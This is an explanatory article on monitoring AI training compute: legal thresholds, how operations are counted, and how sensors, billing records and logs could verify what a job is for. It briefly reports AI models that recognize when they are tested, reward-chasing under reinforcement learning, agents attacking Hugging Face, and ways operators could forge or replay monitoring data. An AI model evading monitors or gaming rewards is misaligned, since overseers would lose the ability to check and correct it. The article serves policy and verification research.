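# Monitoring large AI training runs by compute size and purpose: thresholds, inspections, sensors and software

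## Why the computing power behind AI training is watched

Compute monitoring is a set of proposals, and now a few laws, for overseeing advanced AI through the hardware that trains and runs it. Building one of the most capable models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, buildings to house them and as much electricity as a city uses. Outsiders can notice these more easily than an idea or a file. In the usual scheme, a rule sets a computation threshold, developers declare any project that will exceed it, and inspectors, sensors or software check the declarations. Whether this could work depends a good deal on how companies train models.

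### Chips, weights and operations

An AI chip is a data-centre processor that does the kind of arithmetic AI needs in large amounts. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images. Nvidia sells the best-known ones, and Google and Amazon design their own, called TPU and Trainium. Gaming computers also contain GPUs, but Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, distinguished data-centre chips by the connections between them, which are fast enough for hundreds or thousands of chips to share one job. Chips that work together as a single system form a cluster.

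Training produces a model, a neural network that is in practice a very long list of numbers called weights. The weights determine the model's output for a given input. Training is the search for good values for them, and it takes arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), or operations for short. Each operation is a single step, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal points. A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to produce it. Once training is done, the weights are just a file that anyone with a copy can duplicate without a trace and run on consumer hardware. Shavit therefore focused on the creation of dangerous models and left their later spread to other rules.

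Developers first pre-train a model on an enormous body of text, code or images, using software that adjusts the model's weights so that it predicts the material better. Post-training then makes the model more useful, either by fine-tuning it on narrower data or by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. In early 2024, Sastry, Heim and colleagues wrote in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that these later stages typically need much less compute than pre-training.

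Once a model is trained, running it to answer users is called inference, and its weights stay fixed during this stage. One answer takes very little computing power compared with a training run, but a popular service produces a great many answers. Sastry and colleagues cite a 2021 estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its AI workload. If that share is even roughly typical, most AI chips in use are running finished models rather than training new ones.

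### One step of training

Training repeats the same short routine hundreds of thousands of times. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide from the AI company Hugging Face, divides the routine on a single chip into a forward pass, a backward pass and an update. In the forward pass, the chip runs a batch of examples through the model to get its predictions. In the backward pass, it works back from the error in those predictions to compute a gradient for every weight, which measures how strongly and in which direction a small change in that weight would change the error. An algorithm called the optimiser then uses the gradients to adjust every weight slightly. Recent language models use batches of 4 to 60 million tokens (word fragments). According to the guide, Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens in batches of about 4 million, which works out to about 350,000 repetitions.

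No single chip can train a large model. The hardware has to hold the weights, the gradients and the optimiser's records, which together take about 6,480 gigabytes in 32-bit precision for a model with 405 billion weights. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storage alone would take 81 of them. Finishing in a reasonable time takes far more, so developers spread both the model and the batch over thousands of chips. Each chip processes only its share of the examples, and before each update the chips must pool their gradients over the network so that every copy of the model changes in the same way.

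Because the chips in a large training run pool their results, they all compute, pause to exchange results, and compute again, at the pace of the slowest chip. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford paper on shielding the power grid from the resulting swings in demand, gives the example of a job on 50,000 GPUs that might draw 35 megawatts (MW) while computing and 7 MW while communicating. It puts the drops every few seconds, while *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) puts the cycle at about one second.

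Inference runs only the forward pass. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current a single GPU drew during training and inference, and found that the optimiser's update distinguished training most clearly. Chips that serve a model to users also have no gradients to pool. They may still exchange data, but Shavit notes that they need far less bandwidth to do so. The serving software adds and drops users' requests at every step, so the work has no regular pattern. Sensors use these differences to tell training from inference.

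### The size of a large site

The research group Epoch AI, which tracks the industry through satellite images, permits and company disclosures, ranks Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest known AI data centre as of late November 2026. The site has 1,246 MW of IT power, the electrical capacity for the computing hardware alone, and its chips have about as much computing capacity as 1.48 million H100s. San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's power estimates are off by more than a factor of 1.4 about a fifth of the time. The 99 sites in its database have a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, and Epoch AI calculates that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

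The second-largest site went up quickly, and outsiders can reconstruct much of its history. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* profile begins in February 2024, when builders were clearing land in Indiana. By June 2025 seven buildings were probably running, judging by their finished roofs, and that October the head of Amazon's cloud business confirmed that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were in use there. Epoch AI now estimates the capital cost at $39.3 billion and the peak speed at 1.62 × 10²¹ low-precision (8-bit) operations a second. At that speed the site would take about 17 hours to perform 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in a since-revoked 2023 US executive order. Real jobs run well below peak speed, so reaching that total would take longer, but still only days.

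Several companies can also share one site, so its total power draw isn't enough to tell whose job is running or what it is for. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2, for example, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* profile lists Anthropic and the software company Cursor as users alongside SpaceXAI.

### Operators and verifiers

The operator runs the monitored chips, and the verifier checks the operator's claims. (Much of the literature calls the operator the "prover", a term from computer security.) Shavit assumes an operator who might gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. Open refusal is in some ways an easier problem. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, suggest that a verifier could presume a violation from the refusal itself, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

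Baker and colleagues also explain why companies and states would accept monitoring. A company that spends months on safety testing falls behind one that skips it, and a state that holds back alone may only weaken its own industry. Without a way to check how AI chips are used, governments turn to broader restrictions, such as US export controls on the chips, which block harmless uses along with military ones.

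Monitoring works differently depending on who is monitoring whom. A regulator has legal authority over a company in its own country. It can require the company to keep records, as governments already do for financial transactions, and fine or prosecute anyone who falsifies them.

Many AI developers own few or no chips and rent them from cloud providers, which know who their customers are and how much computing each has bought. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated the cloud market when Sastry and colleagues surveyed it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which developers notify a government or an international body before they train a highly capable model, and providers confirm the notification before giving access to the chips. The Board compares this with airlines checking passenger lists and banks checking identities.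 The provider would in effect do part of the verifier's work, while having a commercial interest in keeping the customers it checks. The Board acknowledges that a developer could also rent chips in a country that doesn't take part.

Rival states have no common authority to punish cheating, and each has to expect the other to use its hackers and engineers to cheat. Shavit cites the START treaties as a precedent, under which Russia let American inspectors check its missiles at random because it wanted the same certainty about American ones. A method that satisfies a domestic regulator can be worthless between rival states. For instance, a chip's built-in power and temperature readings pass through software that the operator controls, and Gargiulo and Kulp warn that the operator could forge them or replay old ones from an authorised job. A regulator may accept that risk because it can prosecute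 forgery, but a rival state cannot.

The idea took its present shape in 2023, when Shavit proposed that chips log occasional snapshots of the weights for inspectors. In 2025 Baker and colleagues described six largely independent layers of verification, though engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. The field turned to trials and prototypes in 2026. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe to one Nvidia chip, and Kimpson and colleagues tested a detector on simulated data-centre power. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) set out a design for a device that taps a cluster's network traffic, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used current measurements to check declared workloads.

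### Four premises

The case for monitoring depends on four premises, all of which must hold. The first is that the most dangerous models take a great deal of compute to make. Sastry and colleagues call the amount of compute one of the most reliable indicators of a system's potential impact, other things being equal. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that training compute for frontier models has doubled roughly every six months over a decade. Shavit acknowledges that his framework's usefulness depends on large-scale training remaining important, and that researchers disagree about whether it will. The premise concerns the newest and most capable systems, for which Baker and colleagues take "large-scale" to mean thousands of high-end chips over several months. Smaller models can also be dangerous, and Shavit gives the example of image-recognition software for terrorist drones, which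 someone could train on a few consumer GPUs and which this kind of monitoring would not cover.

Verifiers must also be able to find and count that compute. Chips are easier to track than data and algorithms, which are information and easily copied, because chips are manufactured objects that sit in a building, use power and produce heat. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, so a verifier could start counting there. Sastry and colleagues add that a government can deny someone a chip far more easily than it can deny them knowledge, so a count can lead to enforcement. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* overview reports that by September 2026 its researchers had covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, across 86 sites, without any power to demand information. A treaty would need to account for much of the rest,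 including any compute that owners had tried to hide.

Counting chips does not show what they are used for, so the third premise is that a verifier can check their use. Shavit compares the position with the early nuclear age, when the same centrifuges could enrich uranium for a power station or, if run for longer and in another configuration, for a bomb. A developer who trains a model for medicine and one who trains a model for crime may need identical hardware, and differ only in code and data. A verifier might want to know only whether a cluster is training or serving users, and the step described above leaves physical traces that help show this. If the verifier also wants to know what the operator trained, on which data and for how many operations, power readings alone will not be enough. Baker and colleagues divide the task differently. The verifier has to confirm that the declared work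 was what the operator says it was, and that no undeclared work went on alongside it, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one.

Monitoring must also keep losses of secrecy, security and freedom acceptable. Weights, algorithms and users' data are among an AI company's most valuable assets, and a state may treat even the location or capacity of its clusters as sensitive. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that these losses can be small because cryptographers and chip designers have found ways to run an agreed test on private data and reveal only the result. Harack also thinks it would be foolhardy to rely on today's versions of that technology against a determined effort by the United States or China. Monitoring devices create a security risk themselves, since a device good enough to detect cheating sits close to information a spy would want. Sastry and colleagues list concentration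 of power and threats to personal privacy among the risks of governing AI through compute. Their first safeguard is to exclude small-scale computing, and Shavit rejects policing citizens' own computers as "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

That safeguard works only while the first premise is true. If dangerous models came to need less compute, the obvious response would be to lower the threshold. Baker and colleagues explain that monitoring would then have to extend to smaller clusters and eventually consumer hardware, with methods precise enough to tell a small violation from statistical noise.

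## Training compute and where to draw the line

A rule that starts from computing power needs a number that a developer can estimate beforehand and a regulator can check afterwards. Nearly every such rule uses training compute, which is easy to confuse with other quantities that come up in the same debates.

Cluster capacity is a speed, measured in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, which would make capacity the car's top speed. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method gets the same result from half the operations, each operation counts double. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, consider effective compute a better guide to risk than the raw total, but much harder to measure. The money a developer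 spends is also a different quantity, because the price of an operation falls every year.

### Counting the operations

The usual calculation multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds of running time

A cluster of 16,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second (roughly an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic), has a combined peak of 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Chips lose time waiting for data and for one another, so a training run might achieve 40% of that peak, or 6.4 × 10¹⁸. Over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the run would perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. It would pass the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ on its nineteenth day and would need six months to pass 10²⁶, the usual American threshold.

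The same calculation works for real models when enough details leak. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an analysis of leaked data, according to which OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Heim and Koessler give the A100's peak as 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If the chips ran at a third of peak, training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

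The share of peak is the hardest of the four numbers for an outsider to get. A cloud provider's bills show the number of chips and days, and the manufacturer publishes the peak speed. The share depends on how well the developer's software runs, and a developer that reports 30% when the truth is 40% understates its total by a quarter. Without the share, a regulator could only assume full speed. For the 16,000-chip run, this gives an upper limit of 1.24 × 10²⁶, which is above the American line, so the regulator could not tell whether the run had crossed it.

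A second method estimates compute from the model instead of the machines. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, calls this the parameter-based approach. The rule of thumb for ordinary language models is six operations per weight per token of training text, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. The largest version of Meta's first Llama model had 65 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so training took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations. Many newer models use only a fraction of their weights on any one token, so the developer has to count the active ones. The study suggests that a verifier compare the totals from the two methods, since a developer who falsified one would have to falsify the other to match.

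Operations also differ in precision. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Vladimir Nesov puts the ratio at 4.4 for Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform*, a December 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. A developer who switches to 8-bit training therefore accumulates operations faster on the same hardware. The statutes below give a number of operations without specifying their precision.

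### What goes into the total

Most published estimates of training compute cover only the final pre-training run, a convention Heim and Koessler defended in 2024. They argued that researchers had established the link between compute and performance only for pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. The highest figure they knew of was 14%. Developers, often at other companies, also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so someone would have to recount the total each time. Heim and Koessler conceded that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

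Recital 111 of the European Union's AI Act counts all the computation that goes into improving a model before release, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material produced by another model). Erben and colleagues propose, as a general test, counting every computation that contributes directly to updating the released model's weights, with specific exclusions allowed. Under this test, training runs that the developer abandons don't count.

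Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. Generating the model's many attempts at a task is technically inference, but the weight updates depend on those attempts. Excluding them from the count could leave out most of the compute used.

The invented figures below show how much the choice can change a total. They start with the 16,000-chip run and add plausible amounts for everything else.

| Stage | Operations added (× 10²⁵) | Running total (× 10²⁵) |
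|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 8.1 |
| Synthetic data | 1.0 | 9.1 |
| Abandoned runs and experiments | 2.5 | 11.6 |

The developer would report 5.0 × 10²⁵ under Heim and Koessler's rule and 9.1 × 10²⁵ under the European recital. Only a rule that included failed runs would put the model above 10²⁶. The choice of rule doesn't affect whether the model crosses the European threshold, because the pre-training run alone is five times that threshold. Heim and Koessler called the exact measuring method "not critical" in 2024, which was reasonable when training compute was growing fourfold a year and leading models were far exceeding the thresholds. The method matters much more if leading models finish just below a threshold, as some now do.

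Developers release updates so often that it is unclear when a modified model becomes a new one. California's legislature tried to settle this in Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. A covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have counted as a separate covered model, while one fine-tuned with fewer would have remained a derivative of the original.

### The lines in law

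President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the first compute threshold in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025. Several legislatures have since enacted their own thresholds.

| Rule | Line | What follows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, cumulative | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Duties apply since August 2025 |
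| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ in general; 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences; clusters of 10²⁰ operations per second with links above 100 gigabits per second | Report training plans, protection of the weights and safety-test results; for clusters, report location and capacity | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a report with each new model and report critical incidents within 15 days; large developers also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
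| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶, with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of frontier models | Similar to California, with annual independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10²⁶, cumulative, set by decree | Identify, assess and reduce risks over the model's life, and keep a system for handling incidents | In force since January 2026 |

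In Europe, a model trained with more compute than the threshold is presumed to be as capable as the most advanced models, though its provider can argue that it is an exception. Erben and colleagues recommend that providers notify the Commission once they have committed resources to pre-training, which would give regulators time to prepare.

The revoked American order shows why a government might want several lines. Models that learn from DNA or protein sequences are far smaller than chatbots but more relevant to biological weapons, and the order set their line a thousand times lower than the general one. Its line for clusters measured speed, and reaching the required 10²⁰ operations per second would have taken about 100,000 H100-class chips. The 16,000-chip cluster above would therefore have fallen below it while training a model at five times the European line. But an owner had to report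 a large enough cluster even if it trained nothing and only served users.

Political bargaining shaped these definitions as much as engineering did. According to a California Assembly committee analysis of SB 53, the bill's backers made concessions to its opponents by raising the revenue line from $100 million to $500 million, excluding models below the compute threshold and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation. The law, as excerpted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier may later pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

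New York's bill originally set a cost threshold as well as a compute threshold. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models above 10²⁶ operations whose compute cost more than $100 million. It also covered cheaper models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the 16,000-chip run would cost about $69 million, which is below the $100 million threshold.

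California and New York put their duties only on developers. The vetoed SB 1047 would also have bound compute providers and auditors, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. Regulators therefore depend heavily on what developers tell them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the European, American and British approaches and found that none had an independent technical way to check a reported compute total or whether a developer had reported every run.

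### A cap instead of a reporting line

All the laws in the table allow developers to train models above the compute thresholds. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, drafted an international agreement that would ban training above 10²⁴ operations. That is a tenth of the total at which European duties begin. Member states would gather their AI chips into declared data centres, where monitors could check that owners used them only for permitted work. No unmonitored site could hold more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

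Sixteen chips that each peak at 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, running at half that speed, together perform 8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. They would take 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or just under four years, to perform 10²⁴ operations, and about two years with 8-bit arithmetic. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about the size of the largest in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate, would take the same cluster nearly 2,000 years at 16 bits. The cluster has only 1,280 gigabytes of memory, about a fifth of what a model with 405 billion weights takes up in training.

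Whether a limit of sixteen chips is too strict depends on what a cheat would be trying to build. Someone who fears only a repeat of today's largest models could tolerate much bigger unmonitored clusters. MIRI fears that better algorithms will make much smaller runs dangerous, and its draft would also restrict research on such algorithms. A cap this low requires a good deal of confidence that compute tracks danger, because a mistake would do much more harm than under a reporting law. The European rule requires extra testing and paperwork from the developer of a harmless model above the line, while the MIRI draft would prevent the model from being built.

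### Compute as a stand-in for danger

The case for compute thresholds, which Heim and Koessler set out when governments were first adopting them, rests on a chain of correlations. More training compute reliably lowers a model's loss, the error in its predictions, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with more risk, because more capable models are more useful to criminals and more people come to rely on them. Developers can also calculate training compute before training starts. Cutting compute to stay under a threshold generally produces a weaker model, and the companies that cross it can afford to meet the regulatory requirements.

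They concluded from this that compute was a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for risk, so regulators should use it only to choose which models to look at. They should then use evaluations of the model itself to decide what precautions it needs. A regulator could impose temporary precautions based on compute alone, if it could lift them later.

Even then, no compute total marked the point where danger begins. Loss falls smoothly as compute rises, but useful skills can appear abruptly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites the development of GPT-3, in which early models scored close to zero on arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from scoring that gives no credit for nearly correct answers. The article argues that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, such as whether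 a car crashes.

Developers have since found other ways to improve a model. GPT-5, released in 2025, used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI estimates cited by Transformer. Erben and colleagues give several reasons why the link between training compute and capability has weakened, including that some models use more compute to reason when answering. A threshold on training compute does not count this extra compute, because it is used after training ends.

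The most direct evidence came on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. According to backslashN, who cites a clarification from the company, the figure includes post-training, so the models were not under the line merely because Anthropic had left out reinforcement learning.

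Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote the same day that some of the models under 10²⁶ FLOPs had advanced the frontier, and that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. By McCandlish's account, the threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. (California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over attacks by its agents on Hugging Face.) In California, a model under 10²⁶ is not legally a frontier model, however capable it is, so its developer doesn't have to publish the report required with each new frontier model.

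Outside estimates had generally been too high. Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of model sizes, had put one generation of Claude Opus models at 3 × 10²⁶ 8-bit operations, and halved the hardware estimate after the disclosure. A regulator relying on such estimates would have thought the models were well over the American threshold.

Better algorithms are the main reason a given capability needs less training compute over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that improvements to language-model algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, or increasing it about 2.5-fold a year. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), put the gain at about sixfold a year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ after two and a half years at the slower rate, or about 15 months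 at the faster one. In 2024 Heim and Koessler expected the relationship between compute and risk to shift gradually, but at sixfold a year a fixed threshold goes out of date faster than most legislatures can amend it.

Compute still matters despite the news. Kaplan's statement covers most of the Claude models, but Nesov thinks the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, probably took more than 10²⁶. McCandlish also called computing resources an important foundation of AI research. The companies with the most compute can use the new algorithms too, and their largest runs will probably keep producing the strongest models. Compute therefore still helps identify the leaders at any given time, but it is a much worse guide to how dangerous a model of a given size will be in two years.

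Lower compute requirements would be a bigger problem for a treaty than for a reporting law. Legislators can lower a law's threshold fairly easily, but a treaty has to keep dangerous projects out of small, hidden sites. BackslashN gives the example of Plan A, a proposal for an internationally managed slowdown. The plan would publish advances in algorithms on the assumption that monitors would be watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than the plan's designers assumed, some unwatched clusters may already be big enough. Another commenter in the thread concluded that covert projects would be easier than the plan allowed for and that a pause could not last as long.

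Nesov was less alarmed. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and the algorithms discovered since are three times as efficient, a rival would still need 10²⁶ operations to match it. Both inputs are Nesov's guesses. Even if they are right, 10²⁶ is only twice the total in the worked example, and another threefold gain in efficiency would bring the requirement below that total.

### Moving the line

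Heim and Koessler saw better algorithms as a reason to lower a threshold. They thought it should be raised if experience shows that models just above it are harmless, or if falling prices bring small companies and universities above it. They also thought that the right level depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can cope with attacks.

The specialists have since proposed moving the line in opposite directions. According to Ansari, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the European line to 10²⁶ and reviewing it regularly. Anthropic treated 10²⁶ as a starting point for regulation when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has proposed lowering the line to 10²⁵ for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

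Much of this disagreement comes from different aims. Erben and colleagues want the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, so it has to rise as the leaders' training runs grow. McCandlish wants it to catch models that are capable in absolute terms, which means lowering it as algorithms improve. Lowered sixfold a year, a threshold that started at 10²⁶ would be about 4.6 × 10²³ after three years, slightly below the training compute of the largest of the first Llama models. By then many developers would have to file reports, all of which would need to be reviewed.

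Either way, someone needs the power to change the threshold. The European Commission can update its threshold under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, though Ansari notes that the Act has no automatic formula for doing so. California's legislature took this kind of flexibility out of SB 53 when it removed the Attorney General's power.

### Triggers other than compute

Revenue is the simplest alternative to compute, and California and New York already combine the two. It is easy to audit, and technical progress can't make it obsolete because it doesn't depend on algorithms. A trigger based on the company would also cover everything a large developer does, including models it never releases. But revenue alone would miss a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell, and would catch large companies whose models are harmless. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*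 (2026), a press release from the Governor of California, recommends a broader approach in which the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), prefers to begin with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

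Testing a model for dangerous capabilities is more direct than measuring its training compute. Heim and Koessler wanted such tests to follow the compute filter, and doubted that they could replace it. A developer can calculate the compute before training starts, but nobody can test the model until it has been built. The capabilities that matter most for speeding up AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation group METR.

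In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggested a measure that falls between compute and capability tests. Companies would agree on limits based on the perplexity of their base models, meaning models after pre-training and before most later training. To calculate it, a developer runs the model on text that was not in its training data and records the probability it gives each token that actually comes next. The average of the logarithms of those probabilities, with the sign reversed, is the log-perplexity, or loss. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among for the next token. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a log-perplexity of 0.99 means about 2.7 options and 0.76 means about 2.1.

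Pachocki published the scores of OpenAI's models on its internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could reason productively in steps. A model that scored about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit that none of them will cross until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

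Unlike compute, this measure reflects better pre-training algorithms, since a more efficient method lowers the loss for the same number of operations. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who called the measure much better than compute alone for that reason.

It does not reflect reinforcement learning, though, and on this point Kaplan had figures to set against Pachocki's. He compared each model's loss with its score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The Chinese news site IT之家 summarised the comparison in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

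| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss on OpenAI's own curve, though they came nearly three years apart.

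Kaplan also worries that developers facing a limit on loss could find ways to improve the number without changing much else, and would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase its score. In Anthropic's own tests, models with larger pre-training runs received lower scores for misaligned behavior, from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, which makes the trend harder to interpret. If the trend is real, limiting pre-training could make models less safe.

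Loss figures are also hard to compare across companies. Developers use different test data and divide text into tokens differently, so 0.8 at one company may not match 0.8 at another. Pachocki concedes this and hopes that greater openness will produce a way to convert between them. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports the same objection from Microsoft's AI chief and notes that Pachocki proposed neither a first limit nor a date. A more basic weakness for a regulator is that an outsider can check a loss figure only with access to the model and to test data that the developer has kept out of training, whereas chips and electricity leave traces outside the company.

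Kaplan would combine several measures instead: benchmark scores taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors who work inside the company, and a delay before developers use a new model to build its successor. Kaplan would also track how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers some of the same topics, with figures on how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its compute.

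California may turn the last of these into a rule. In November 2026, the governor's expert group recommended that developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Under the plan, the state would also gain the power to cap the compute a company uses to have AI do AI research, according to the podcast host Rob Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. The legislature has not yet voted on any of this. Such a cap would avoid having to choose a size at which a model becomes dangerous. To enforce it, however, the state would have to distinguish a chip running an AI researcher from an identical chip answering a customer's question.

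## What the purpose of a computing job is and how it can be checked

California's proposed cap would apply to some computing jobs but not others, even when they run on identical chips, so somebody would have to decide what each job is for. People in this debate use "purpose" in four senses, and a regulator needs different evidence to check each one.

Suppose a drug company rents 1,000 chips from a cloud provider to train a model that predicts which molecules will bind to a protein. The type of work is training, its role is to build a product, its subject matter is biology, and the end user is the drug company. If an AI developer ran the same job to test a new training method, the role and end user would change but the calculations would not. If the drug company finished training and began running the model, only the type of work would change.

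### What evidence could settle each sense

Physical signals can help identify the type of work, because a training job has a regular rhythm and an update step that serving users lacks. Software can look for similar differences in power use, network traffic and memory activity. Ansari describes classifiers, trained on records from an MIT computing cluster, that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Those operators were cooperating, and as of April 2026 nobody had systematically tested the classifiers against operators who disguise their jobs. Accuracy also falls when a developer spreads training over several providers. Power readings alone can't separate AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation or financial modelling.

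The purpose of a job is what the company gains from it, such as a better next model, a safer one or revenue from customers. Sensors are little help in checking this, because the arithmetic is the same whoever asked for the work. The evidence is in the job logs, which can show who started the work, which code and data it used and where the output went. The company writes those logs, so an outsider needs access to them and some reason to believe them.

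A job's role has become the sense of "purpose" that matters most to people who worry about AI speeding up its own development. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, examined their case the following month. It found that automated research could be dangerous in two ways, by bringing risks forward so that defenders have less time to prepare and by reducing human oversight. Neither danger depends on the size of any single training run.

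Code and data are the best evidence of a computing job's subject matter. A file of protein sequences is easy to recognise, and the revoked US order relied on this when it set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) goes further, proposing that regulators judge a model by whether its training data suits its intended use. This approach works best for narrow models. A general chatbot trains on text about nearly everything, so a list of its datasets would show that they include some biology but would reveal very little about what anyone plans to do with the model.

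Customer records provide evidence of who the end user is. Cloud providers already collect chip-hours, chip types and network use for billing, and Ansari considers monitoring based on these records deployable now. Know-your-customer checks, which banks use against money laundering, would add the customer's owners, key staff and stated purpose. But a customer whom one provider turns away can split its work among others. The UN Scientific Advisory Board includes the amount and allocation of compute among the things that verifiers can check today or soon. Billing records support this for how chips are divided among customers, but they provide much less evidence of how each customer divides its chips among purposes.

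### Intent

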